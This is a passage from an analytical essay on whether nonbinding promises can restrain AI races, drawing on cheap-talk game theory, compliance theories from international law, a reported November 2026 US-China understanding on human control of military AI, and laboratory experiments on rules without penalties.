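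This is a hunch backed by an analogy, but it has some logic, because nobody in the original game wants to cheat a rival who trusts them. A developer would break its promise only if it feared that the rival did not believe it and was going to race. The dispute is therefore whether each side can become confident enough that the other trusts it. Aumann showed that the words alone give neither side a reason for that confidence. In practice, people who have just exchanged promises often seem to trust each other more, and laboratory tests of promises made before play can measure how much more. None of this helps with the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would cheat even a rival who trusted it completely.

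### When words cost something

Pure cheap talk is an extreme case. At the other extreme, listeners can check whatever a speaker discloses, so the speaker may stay silent but can't lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the range between them, where the speaker can lie but faces a penalty for it. A declaration can move into that range if somebody will penalise the speaker for breaking it.

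In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose support at home. This *audience cost* makes the threat more believable, because a leader who was bluffing would be less willing to risk it. Fearon thought democratic leaders would usually face higher audience costs than others and could therefore send clearer signals.

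The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose racing alone yields 5, as in the earlier version of the game, but breaking a public promise lowers a leader's payoff by 1.5. Racing then yields 3.5 against a restrained rival and 0.5 against a racing one, so restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. Without the penalty, racing is better whatever the rival does; with it, the choice depends on how confident the leader is that the rival will hold back. However, voters may forgive a leader who breaks a promise because the other side was racing too. Racing then yields 3.5 or 2, and *p* has to exceed 0.8 for restraint to be better. The penalty also applies only if the breach is discovered.

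Repetition can also hold rivals to a promise. Suppose the developers play the same harsh game many times, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A cheat gains 1 today, by getting 5 instead of 4, and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain as long as each developer values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. States may also worry about their reputation in other dealings. But the threat of retaliation only works if the rival notices the cheating and there are later rounds. A company that believes the first powerful system will decide the whole contest has little reason to care about later rounds.

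Breaking a private promise can also hurt the leader who made it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. No public audience could have punished President Kennedy for breaking this promise, but Soviet leaders could have embarrassed him by publishing it, and they would have had little reason to believe his next one. Private assurances can also be more specific than public ones, since a leader can tell a rival things that would cause an outcry at home. Outsiders rarely know whether leaders have given such assurances.

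In *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations* (2002), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner offer an explanation for why governments make so many public promises, and in such moral language, if most of those promises are so weak. A government gives up nothing by condemning an atrocity, and would look like a bad partner if it refused. Reliable and unreliable governments therefore use the same words, so a listener learns almost nothing from them, though it would learn a lot from a refusal. Goldsmith and Posner allow that talk can still help states coordinate, for instance by settling which acts will count as a breach.

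### Formal models of AI races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and the chance of a disaster depends on how many precautions the winner took. Surprisingly, the danger increases as the teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A leader that knows its rival is just behind has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay in front, whereas teams that know nothing about their positions have less reason to think that taking fewer precautions will win them the race.

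This is consistent with the restraint game, where the useful information was about the rival's intentions, but it suggests that the two kinds of disclosure could work against each other. Companies that publish detailed results about what their models can do, as the signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed to do for non-sensitive findings, may reassure rivals that they are being careful while also showing them how close the race is.

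*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira, models developers who choose whether to pledge to act safely. Penalising every developer who takes risks can do harm, because some risk-taking is worthwhile. Outcomes are better when pledging is optional and peers or institutions punish only developers who break a pledge. This is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but the result depends on the punishment, which a purely nonbinding declaration lacks.

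### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

The United States and China did not sign the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration, but their presidents have discussed a limit of their own. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific leaders. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover far more than the second, and Bessent did not explain which he meant.

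The official Chinese account is different. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. They present this as Xi's own position, do not list it among the points both presidents agreed on, and do not mention military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

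Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had already told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimum limits. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

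Xi's part of the message repeated what he had said at the White House in September, that AI must always be "under human control". Trump had wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026), so his talk of guardrails was more surprising, and a surprising statement can give others reason to change their expectations. But Goldsmith and Posner would expect both leaders to endorse human control whatever their plans, because a president who told the world that machines could start a war would frighten his allies and his own voters.

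Sobel and Crawford's theory supports the understanding a little more. Both governments want to avoid an accidental war, and both want to hide how good their weapons are. Because their interests only partly overlap, they could honestly exchange only rough statements, so the vagueness of "major" and "involved" does not prove that the words are meaningless. But the two sides need to attach the same meaning to these rough categories, and by Trump's account they never discussed what that meaning was.

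Whether the understanding could change behaviour depends mostly on the payoffs. Here, "restrain" means requiring a person to approve every major attack, and "race" means allowing software to order one. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI. If he is right, automating these decisions brings little advantage over a restrained rival, the game resembles the one with a payoff of 3, and greater confidence in each other could lead both sides to keep people in charge. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries. If speed wins battles, the payoff may be closer to 5, in which case both armies will automate these decisions regardless of what their presidents said in Shenzhen.

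Even with the friendlier payoffs, the announcement was a poor way to raise confidence. Farrell and Rabin argue that two parties' statements reinforce each other when they name the same plan and cancel out when they name different plans. Bessent and the Chinese government did neither, because "AI under human control" is compatible with his rule, but a Chinese general could accept it and still let software choose when to attack, as long as a person could switch the software off.

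The audience costs are also small, and larger for the United States than for China. American politicians could quote Bessent's interview if the Pentagon gave software the power to launch a major operation. Chinese leaders made no public promise about military decisions that they could be accused of breaking. In either country, people outside the armed forces would struggle to learn whether an officer had considered an attack carefully or had approved a computer's recommendation in a few seconds.

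Further talks could do more than the announcement did. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that a long exchange of costless messages can sometimes achieve what a single message cannot. Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Officials could use those meetings to settle which operations count as major and what counts as each kind of involvement.

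### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Xi had made a narrower commitment with Joe Biden when they met in Lima two years earlier. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders accepted "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. In remarks published by the American Presidency Project, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

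This text was no more binding than the Shenzhen understanding, but it was a much better signal. Both governments put it in writing, and it named a single decision that everyone can identify. The temptation to break it is also small, because it is hard to see what a government would gain by letting software decide to start a nuclear war, even if its rival kept people in charge. If "racing" alone had a payoff of only 1 in the restraint game, each side would restrain once it thought the other had a 0.4 chance of doing so.

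That low threshold makes the promise easy to believe but hard to credit with any effect. Two governments that already put the chance at 0.5 would have kept humans in control without meeting in Lima. The statement also didn't quickly lead to agreement on harder questions. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little further cooperation followed until the two countries agreed to open their dialogue on AI in September 2026.

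## Why states keep promises that nobody enforces

Most states keep most of their promises without an international police force. But it is often hard to tell whether a promise made any difference, as with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Scholars of international law have proposed at least eight explanations for why states keep their promises. Each describes a different mechanism, so each also implies something about when states will break their word.

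### Coincidence and coercion

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner give the most sceptical answer in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), which extends their argument about moral rhetoric to law. They think apparent compliance is often *coincidence of interest*, meaning that each state does what suits it and the rule describes the result. In other cases, a strong state coerces a weak one and would have done so without any rule. One of their examples is the old custom that navies spare coastal fishing boats in wartime. They argue that navies left the boats alone when they were not worth taking and seized them when they had some military use.

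Goldsmith and Posner accept that two states can cooperate when each threatens to stop if the other does, but they doubt that a treaty can get many states to give something up for a common benefit. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, replies that a few case studies cannot support such sweeping claims. His objection is fair, but Goldsmith and Posner's view is still a useful starting point, because support for any rival theory must include a case in which a state gave something up.

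### Reputation

Two states that exchange favours can punish each other by stopping. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) argues that the United States and Canada have kept their 1909 treaty on boundary waters for a century because each knows that its own breach would end the other's compliance. This threat does not work in human rights, since no government will start abusing its own citizens to punish another for abusing theirs. Concern for reputation is supposed to give states a reason to comply in such cases.

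Guzman accepts the sceptics' premise that states are rational and selfish. A state that usually keeps its word can still get more in return for its next promise, so it has a selfish reason to protect its good name. It complies when

*g* ≤ *d* × *L*

where *g* is what it would gain by breaking its word, *d* is the chance that others find out, and *L* is the value of the future cooperation it would then lose. (His own version leaves out *d*, because it assumes that other states see everything.)

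Suppose a country could gain $60 million by overfishing in breach of an agreement. If other governments found out, they would offer it worse terms in later negotiations, which would cost it $10 million a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, the total loss, *L*, is $100 million. The country keeps its word if discovery is certain, but overfishes if the chance of discovery is one half, because the expected loss is then only $50 million.

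How much a breach damages a state's reputation depends on what observers expected. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to comply if compliance costs at most $80 million, and a state with a bad reputation to comply if it costs at most $40 million. When compliance costs $20 million, observers expect both states to comply and learn nothing when they do, as in Guzman's example of Iceland promising Lesotho not to invade. At $60 million, the state with a good reputation damages it by breaching, and the other can improve its reputation by complying. At $100 million, observers expect both to breach, so a breach does little damage to either state's reputation.

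Reputation can therefore support only promises that are moderately hard to keep. The Lima statement is probably too easy to keep to earn either government any credit. A promise to forgo an AI system that could decide the outcome of a war may be too hard, because if everyone expects governments to break it under pressure, breaking it will not surprise anyone.

The fishing example also assumed that a breach would hurt the country in all its later negotiations. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that governments think this way. They imagine hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then botches your website. If he has just moved in nearby, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and no longer let him look after your house, but if you have known him since he was small, you conclude only that he can't program. Most governments have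 known each other for a long time, so they also limit what they infer from a breach. On this account, a breach lowers trust only in agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that the offender values no more than the one it broke. If just $3 million of the $10 million a year came from fishing agreements, *L* drops to $30 million and the country overfishes even when it is sure to be caught.

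Governments sometimes retaliate in an unrelated field. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) because of China's human rights record. Downs and Jones call this coercion, because the United States was applying pressure where China was vulnerable and had not concluded that China would cheat on tariffs.

Guzman answers that having separate reputations in different areas can strengthen a state's incentive to keep its promises. If America's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more. This argument works where a government expects to make many more deals of the same kind. It applies less well to AI, because nobody knows how many agreements there will be or how much governments will want them.

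Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, asks whether the reputation at stake is the state's or the government's. States last indefinitely, but the governments that decide whether to comply may expect to be gone in a few years. A fisheries minister who looks only four years ahead sees a loss of $40 million and takes the $60 million gain. Foreign observers will also forgive a country sooner if they expect its next government to behave differently. And when a problem needs everybody's participation, excluding an offender makes the problem worse. Brewster's example is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, where expelling a country that missed its target would harm the climate more than the missed target did. A country expelled from an AI agreement for tolerating a self-copying system would presumably also stop sending incident reports.

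Her most damaging objection is that the theory can fit any outcome. When President Bush raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of WTO rules, a reputation theorist could have said that he had harmed America's credibility in every field, or only in agreements about politically sensitive goods. Unless somebody specifies the size of the loss beforehand, "reputation" is just a label for whatever a state's other interests don't explain. The fishing numbers illustrate the reasoning but have the same defect, because nobody has a good way to measure *L*.

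### Why governments choose a weaker promise

Governments often make nonbinding commitments even though these are harder for others to believe. In a 1991 article on informal agreements, Charles Lipson pointed to speed, flexibility and secrecy as reasons. A nonbinding commitment usually needs no ratification, and governments can revise it easily or keep it secret, as with Robert Kennedy's assurance about the missiles in Turkey. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, add that softer commitments infringe less on sovereignty, make compromise easier between states that want different things, and help governments deal with uncertainty.

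Guzman and Meyer think the argument that states choose nonbinding agreements for speed is overstated. Few dictators or prime ministers need to fear that their legislature will block a treaty, and an American president can often make a binding agreement without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Guzman and Meyer suggest that states also want to limit the losses from a breach. A buyer who breaks a contract pays damages to the seller, but when a state loses its good name, nobody gains what it lost. Breaking a binding treaty does more harm to a state's reputation, so choosing one increases the two governments' combined loss if either breaks it.

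For example, suppose a breach destroys 30 units of joint value, and the offender loses a further 10 if the promise was a declaration or 40 if it was a treaty. If the chance of a breach is 30 per cent under a declaration and 20 per cent under a treaty, the expected losses are 0.3 × 40 = 12 and 0.2 × 70 = 14. The declaration is better for the two governments together, although it leads to more breaches. If the treaty cut the chance to 10 per cent, its expected loss would be 7 and the treaty would be better.

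When states can easily leave a rule, they can also change a bad one without everyone's consent. Meyer (2009), in *Soft Law as Delegation*, argues that a nonbinding form encourages the states with the most at stake to update a rule by departing from it, whereas formal renegotiation would give every party a veto. This could suit AI, since a definition of self-replication might be out of date within a year. But the governments best placed to revise it would be those with the most advanced developers, who have the most to gain from a looser rule.

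All these advantages make a signature less informative. A government that could gain 25 by cheating has no reason to join a treaty if it would lose 40 by breaking it, but it will sign a declaration if it would lose only 10. Observers therefore can't rule out that a signatory of the declaration plans to cheat. Skipping ratification is faster, but a leader then can't show how much the agreement matters to him by fighting for ratification. Secrecy removes the domestic audience that could punish a breach.

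Even weak promises can last. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers in 1979, then stopped seeking ratification after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In 1982 the Reagan administration said it would not ratify the treaty either, but Reagan announced that the United States would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer report that both sides did so for several years. Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, accusing the Soviets of violations. Reciprocity may be enough to explain the restraint, because each government could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Governments can't use satellites to check what a company is training its AI models to do.

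### Legitimate rules and honest failures

Thomas Franck thought that states also obey some rules because they regard them as legitimate. He opened a 1988 article with the case of a ship carrying Chinese-made Silkworm missiles to Iran. The Pentagon wanted to intercept it because the missiles would endanger American ships in the Gulf. The State Department objected that intercepting the ship would amount to a blockade under the laws of war and neutrality, and the ship sailed on. The United States had the power to stop it and a military reason to do so, so pure coincidence does not easily explain the case. However, officials may also have wanted to avoid a war with Iran.

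Franck identified four properties that make a rule legitimate and so more likely to attract compliance:

- *Determinacy* means that states can tell what the rule requires. The Beijing scientists' line on self-replication does better here than their line on power-seeking.
- *Symbolic validation* means that ceremony or pedigree marks the rule as authoritative, as when heads of state sign a text at the United Nations.
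- *Coherence* means that the rule treats like cases alike and fits with wider principles. A ban on self-copying systems that exempted armies would need a good reason for the exemption.
- *Adherence* means that the rule was made in the way that the community's rules about rule-making require. A statement by scientists has almost none, however wise it is.

The list helps a drafter to see where a text is weak, but it doesn't say how much legitimacy outweighs how much temptation.

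Abram and Antonia Chayes doubted that temptation causes most breaches. In Downs and Jones's summary, they emphasised three other causes: ambiguous language, states that lack the capacity to do what they promised, and social or economic change that nobody foresaw. A country with long, busy borders, for example, may try hard to stop the trade in endangered species and still fail. The Chayeses would manage compliance by having governments report what they do, clarify disputed terms and help those that are struggling. Downs and Jones see a danger in this leniency, because governments partly control all three causes. A government that wants to cheat can insist on vague wording or underfund its inspectors, then blame the breach on unclear terms or a lack of money.

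### How a rule gets inside a government

Harold Koh's theory of *transnational legal process* describes how governments come to follow a rule they have agreed on. Somebody provokes a dispute about the rule (interaction), the parties argue over what it means (interpretation), and officials build the winning interpretation into their own laws and routines (internalisation). After enough rounds, officials follow the rule because it is part of how they normally work.

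Koh illustrated this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to test space-based defences using new technology. Senators and former negotiators challenged this reading. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and concluded that the administration was wrong. Congress then refused to pay for tests that the traditional reading prohibited. When the Senate approved another arms treaty in 1988, it attached a condition that presidents could not reinterpret a treaty in this way. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

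Many of these senators already disliked the missile programme, but the treaty gave them an argument that colleagues with no strong view of the programme could accept. They also had more leverage than a nonbinding declaration would give domestic critics, because the treaty was binding, the Senate had approved it, and Congress controlled the programme's funding. Internalisation also has limits, as no internal routine stopped President Bush from withdrawing from the treaty in 2002.

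In *A Theory of Expressive International Law*, Geisinger and Stein (2007) complain that Koh describes how internalisation happens without saying when it will. They make a similar complaint about Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, whose theory of *acculturation* holds that states adopt the beliefs and habits of the states around them. Whereas a persuaded government has considered the arguments for a rule and accepts them, an acculturated one conforms because that is what respectable states do. For example, Martha Finnemore found that after UNESCO began to promote national science agencies in the 1950s, even countries with very little science set them up. Acculturation would therefore produce many signatures and new offices but less change in practice. Most signatories of the Call for Control have no frontier developer, which fits this prediction but also fits the simpler explanation that they gave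 up nothing by signing.

### Tipping points and esteem

This kind of conformity should build on itself. Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a *norm life cycle* in 1998. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once roughly a third of all states have joined, others follow in a "cascade" because they want to belong, often with little pressure at home, and eventually people stop arguing about the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the landmine ban, which had about 60 supporters in May 1997 and more than 120 signatories by the end of that year.

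By the one-third measure, an AI red line would need about 65 countries, and the Call for Control had 20 at its launch. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a norm cannot tip without "critical" states, those whose absence would defeat its purpose, so which countries join matters more than how many. France and Britain, which both produced landmines, backed the landmine ban in mid-1997. The equivalent for AI would be the United States or China. The one-third figure comes from a handful of norms that did spread, so a campaigner can't learn from it how many others stalled at the same point.

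Geisinger and Stein explain the pull of the group with a sum. A government multiplies how sure it is of each consequence of an act, from 0 to 100, by how good or bad it thinks that consequence is, from −100 to 100. It then adds up the results and acts if the total is positive. Their invented example is a government that is considering detention without trial:

| Expected consequence | Certainty | Value | Product |
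|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer terrorist attacks | 50 | +50 | +2,500 |
| Less civil liberty | 40 | −40 | −1,600 |
| Disapproval from other states | 30 | −10 | −300 |

The total is +600, so the government detains people. Suppose it then learns from a treaty that nearly all the states it wants to associate with oppose the practice, and its certainty of disapproval rises to 95. The last product becomes −950 and the total falls to −50, so the government stops, although its own view of detention has not changed. A new democracy anxious for acceptance might rate disapproval at −50. It would stop even at a certainty of 30, because its total would be −600.

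This is McAdams's attitude signal applied to states, and a nonbinding declaration could send it as effectively as a treaty. But how much a government minds disapproval, here −10, matters as much as how certain it is that others disapprove. A government that rated disapproval at −5 would carry on detaining people even if it were certain that others objected. The great powers in AI may also mind disapproval too little to change what they do.

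### Telling the theories apart

| Theory | An observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Coincidence or coercion | Conduct is the same before and after the promise, and changes when interests or a stronger state's demands do |
| Reputation | Governments cheat more when a breach will stay secret or when they expect to lose office, and offenders get worse terms later |
| Legitimacy | With equal temptation, states obey clear and properly made rules more than vague or irregular ones |
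| Managed compliance | Breaches fall after clarification or technical help, with no new penalty |
| Transnational legal process | Officials go on applying a rule after the leaders who accepted it have gone |
| Acculturation | States copy institutions that they have little use for, and practice lags behind |
| Norm life cycle | Adoption is slow until about a third of states have joined, then speeds up even where nobody campaigned |
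| Esteem | States eager for acceptance change most when they learn that others disapprove |

Several of these observations could occur together, since a government contains many people with different motives. *Moral Reasoning in International Law* makes this point against single-motive theories, noting that some people comply because they fear punishment and others because they think the norm is right.

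If a state keeps a promise that it could have broken in secret, fear for its reputation and a wish for esteem are poor explanations, and legitimacy or internalised routine becomes more likely. This inference works only if the state had something to gain from breaking the promise. Cases that meet both conditions are difficult to find, because an act that other governments could not see is usually hidden from researchers as well, at least until the archives open.

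## Laboratory experiments on rules without penalties

In a laboratory, researchers can see every choice, even those hidden from other players. They can also fix the payoffs, remove the penalty and change only the message, which lets them measure the message's effect. The drawback is that most players are students with a few dollars at stake.

### A spinner in a game of Chicken

In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) tested the claim that a bystander with no authority can direct traffic. They recruited 103 undergraduates to play Hawk-Dove for real money. The payoffs were those in the earlier table of the two drivers, with each point worth a dollar. Each student played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent. Some sessions had no guidance. In others, a message before each round picked out one of the two outcomes in which one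 player pushes on and the other holds back, and the researchers told everyone that they were free to ignore it.

The researchers tested whether it matters who sends the message by using three sources. One was a spinner that the experimenter spun in front of everyone. Another was a "leader" chosen by drawing a ticket number from an envelope. The third was a leader who had done best in a quiz about a recent election, which the researchers hoped would confer a little legitimacy. The researchers secretly gave the leaders the same sequence of messages to send that the spinner had produced, so only the source differed.

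| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader drawn at random | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

In the sessions without a message, a choice counts as a "match" if the message would have recommended it, so chance alone would produce matches about half the time.

The spinner result is the clearest support for the focal point theory, because nobody credits a spinner with authority or knowledge. The source of the message mattered less than one might expect. The quiz winners did significantly better than the spinner but hardly differed from the leaders drawn at random. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the random leaders and the spinner about one time in eight (p = 0.13). Afterwards, the students rated opponents who had pushed on against the message as distinctly less fair than those who had pushed on in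 line with it, so even an arbitrary spinner had produced something like a norm within an hour.

Some clashes remained despite the message, although the theory predicts none. If each player independently follows the message 76 per cent of the time, both will follow it in about 58 per cent of pairs (0.76 × 0.76). That is well above the 26 per cent that would match without a message, but many pairs would still fail to coordinate.

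### Adding a law and changing the payoffs

The spinner experiment did not mention law, but *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) put a legal rule into two imagined disputes. Each dispute had one version where the parties needed to coordinate and one where they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Respect for the law should affect people in both versions, while a focal point should work only in the coordination version. Any extra effect in that version is therefore evidence that the law acts as a focal point.

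In the first dispute, 361 adults recruited online imagined that someone had stolen their kitten and that a stranger, Morgan, had bought it in good faith. Each participant and Morgan had to either insist on keeping the cat or give in, without knowing what the other would do. In one version, if both insisted, the cat would vanish and might be destroyed, which the researchers valued at a loss of $200 each. If Morgan insisted, the participant therefore did better by giving in, which was worth $0. In the other version, if both insisted, a responsible stranger would adopt the cat, which was worth $50 to each, so insisting was always the better choice. Some participants read that an old court case made Morgan the owner, but the police and the courts would take no action.

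In the second dispute, 92 law students imagined negotiating over what a party should pay for breaking a contract. Some read that if a contract said nothing on the subject, the law supplied the term the other side wanted. This was only a default rule, which the parties could replace with any term they agreed on.

| Dispute | Gave in with no law | Gave in when the law favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|
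| Cat: both insisting is the worst result | 56% | 73% |
| Cat: insisting is always better | 34% | 36% |
| Contract: no deal is the worst result | 28% | 58% |
| Contract: no deal is better than giving in | 10% | 22% |

The law had more effect on people who needed to coordinate, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the table suggests. In the cat dispute, the law moved 17 per cent of people in one version and 2 per cent in the other, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in eight. The contract experiment found a statistically significant difference, but an average of only 23 students read each version. Both experiments used hypothetical situations, so participants had nothing to lose.

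Ninety-seven of the cat owners said they had made their choice because it was deserved. The law barely affected them, even when insisting might kill the cat. A focal point influences people who are trying to predict what the other side will do, but these owners seem to have been thinking about their rights.

An earlier experiment by Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter, which McAdams and Nadler review, used a game closer to the one about two developers and restraint. Everyone did best if all the players picked the same option, but picking it alone was costly. The researchers announced a 10 per cent chance of a 200-cent punishment for picking the other option, and raised that option's payoff by 20 cents so that its average value stayed the same. More people then chose the first option. McAdams and Nadler point out that students may have inferred from the word "punished" what the researchers wanted,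 and that cautious players would have avoided the fine anyway.

### When every player gains by cheating

In a public-goods game, the group does best if everyone contributes to a common fund, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. It is a prisoner's dilemma with more players, so theory predicts that a message alone will have little effect on contributions.

Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, had 102 students in Switzerland play such a game in groups of three. Each student had 20 points, worth about $9, and every point in the common fund paid half a point to each member. A student who contributed all 20 got 10 back and so lost 10, while the other two gained 10 each. The rule required everyone to contribute everything. A "mild" law deducted 4 points from anyone who contributed less, which was too little to outweigh the 10 they saved, and a "severe" law deducted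 14. The researchers imposed the laws on 42 of the students. The other 60 voted on each law first. These are the average contributions, as a share of the full amount:

| | No law | Mild law | Severe law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed by the researchers | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Put to a vote | 22% if the group rejected the mild law, 15% if it rejected the severe one | 64% | 96% |

The severe law raised contributions whether it was imposed or chosen by vote. The mild law had no detectable effect when imposed, but groups that voted for it contributed about three times as much as groups that voted against it.

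Passing the mild law seems to have changed the behaviour of both its supporters and its opponents. Students who voted for it contributed 62 per cent when it passed and 17 per cent when it failed, while those who voted against it contributed 68 and 23 per cent. The difference therefore doesn't seem to be a selection effect, in which generous people vote for the law and would have contributed anyway.

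Tyran and Feld explain the result by the vote's effect on expectations. Students expected the other two members to contribute about 25 per cent when neither had supported the mild law, and about 95 per cent when both had. Many people are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute if they think that others will. McAdams and Nadler observe that for such people the game is not really a prisoner's dilemma, because they get some satisfaction from matching a partner's contribution. Their situation is closer to the friendlier version of the restraint game, where each developer holds back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

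The experiment doesn't show what a vote on a rule without a penalty would do, because even the mild law took 4 points from anyone who broke it. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) reports an experiment in which mild legal sanctions partly replaced the players' own enforcement of the norm, although overall compliance still rose.

Several later experiments also found that people comply better with rules their group has chosen. But when researchers built on Tyran and Feld's design with students and workers in China, participants cooperated most under a law imposed from outside, and their contributions varied with how readily they accepted authority. Voting on a rule may therefore improve compliance mainly among people who think voting is the proper way to make rules.

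### A stated minimum with the incentives held fixed

Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, separated a rule's requirement from the incentives behind it. They had 108 students in Siena play a public-goods game in groups of six. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token in the common fund paid 0.3 to each member. The instructions required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session, though students could contribute any amount.

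Each student had a one in twelve chance of being inspected. An inspected student lost 1.2 tokens for every token their contribution fell below the minimum, or gained 1.2 for every token above it. An extra token in the fund therefore earned its contributor 0.4 tokens on average, 0.3 from the fund and 0.1 from inspections (1.2 ÷ 12), while keeping it earned 1. This was true for all three minimums, so a selfish player would contribute nothing in any session.

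Contributions nevertheless differed significantly with the stated minimum. The amounts students expected from one another also differed, as the focal point theory predicts. But so did the amounts they said they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. The minimum had apparently changed how much they were willing to give as well as what they expected from other people. The researchers tested each minimum in only one session of 36 students, so something peculiar to a session could account for part of the difference.

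Galbiati and Vertova's *How laws affect behavior* (2014) is the paper most relevant to nonbinding prohibitions. It reports that a stated obligation had a sizeable effect on cooperation even without an incentive, and that adding a weak incentive helped sustain high contributions.

These results count against the idea that words work only when interests are aligned. They also seem to conflict with Tyran and Feld's finding that an imposed mild law had almost no effect. The wording may explain this. Tyran and Feld used deliberately neutral language and called the penalty a "deduction", so their students may have seen the rule as a small charge, while Galbiati and Vertova's students may have seen theirs as a demand. Tyran and Feld also asked students to contribute everything, which some may have thought unreasonable. These experiments can't show which difference mattered.

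The effect of a stated minimum also fades. In a repeated version of the game, Galbiati and Vertova (2008) found that obligations changed how quickly contributions declined but did not stop the decline. An unexpected increase in the minimum raised contributions temporarily. Another public-goods experiment, *What Makes Law to Change Behavior?*, found that a small incentive had a lasting effect on its own, but only a temporary one when players were also told what they should do. The suggested reason is that a stated standard makes it more obvious when others fall short, which discourages conditional cooperators.

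### Promises before play

The players in these experiments received their rule from someone else or voted on it, but negotiators can also make promises directly to each other. McAdams and Nadler report that in many experiments, players who wanted the same outcome coordinated better when they could exchange costless messages. They expect talk to be less reliable when players want different outcomes, since each can use the messages to insist on their preferred one.

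Even in public-goods games, many studies have found that face-to-face discussion significantly increases contributions. Tyran and Feld say this appears to be because people use the discussion to commit themselves to contributing. This supports Farrell and Rabin's suspicion that talk has more effect than Aumann's objection implies.

Tyran and Feld's vote is a rough test of the objection that a cheat would make the same promise as an honest player. A student who plans to contribute nothing ends with 24.4 points if the group rejects the mild law and the other two members each contribute 22 per cent of their points. If the law passes and they each contribute 64 per cent, he ends with 28.8, even after losing 4 for breaking it. He therefore wants the law to pass, so his vote for it is weak evidence of what he will do.

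The contributions support this, since people who voted for the law contributed no more than those who voted against it. Yet students expected two supporters of the law to contribute 95 per cent, far more than supporters actually did. The votes apparently made people more confident in one another, although they did not show who deserved that confidence, and contributions also rose. The test is only rough because the vote also decided whether the 4-point deduction would apply.

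Advice can work in a similar way. In an experiment by Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher, which McAdams and Nadler also describe, each player left private advice for a successor and earned more if the successor did well. The two players in each game preferred different outcomes. Successors relied heavily on the advice, even though their advisers knew little that they didn't. They may have trusted it because the adviser shared their interests, which a rival company or government often does not.

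### Differences from real declarations

Under the mild law in Tyran and Feld's experiment, a student who contributed nothing saved 10 points and lost 4 to the deduction, so complying cost 6 points, or about $2.70. Many people will give up that much to follow a rule their group has chosen, but this is weak evidence of how many would give up a lead in a valuable market. The students also decided alone and had no investors or boards to satisfy. Cheating earned a student only a little more, whereas a company that cheats may take customers and staff from its competitors, which puts pressure on them to cheat too.

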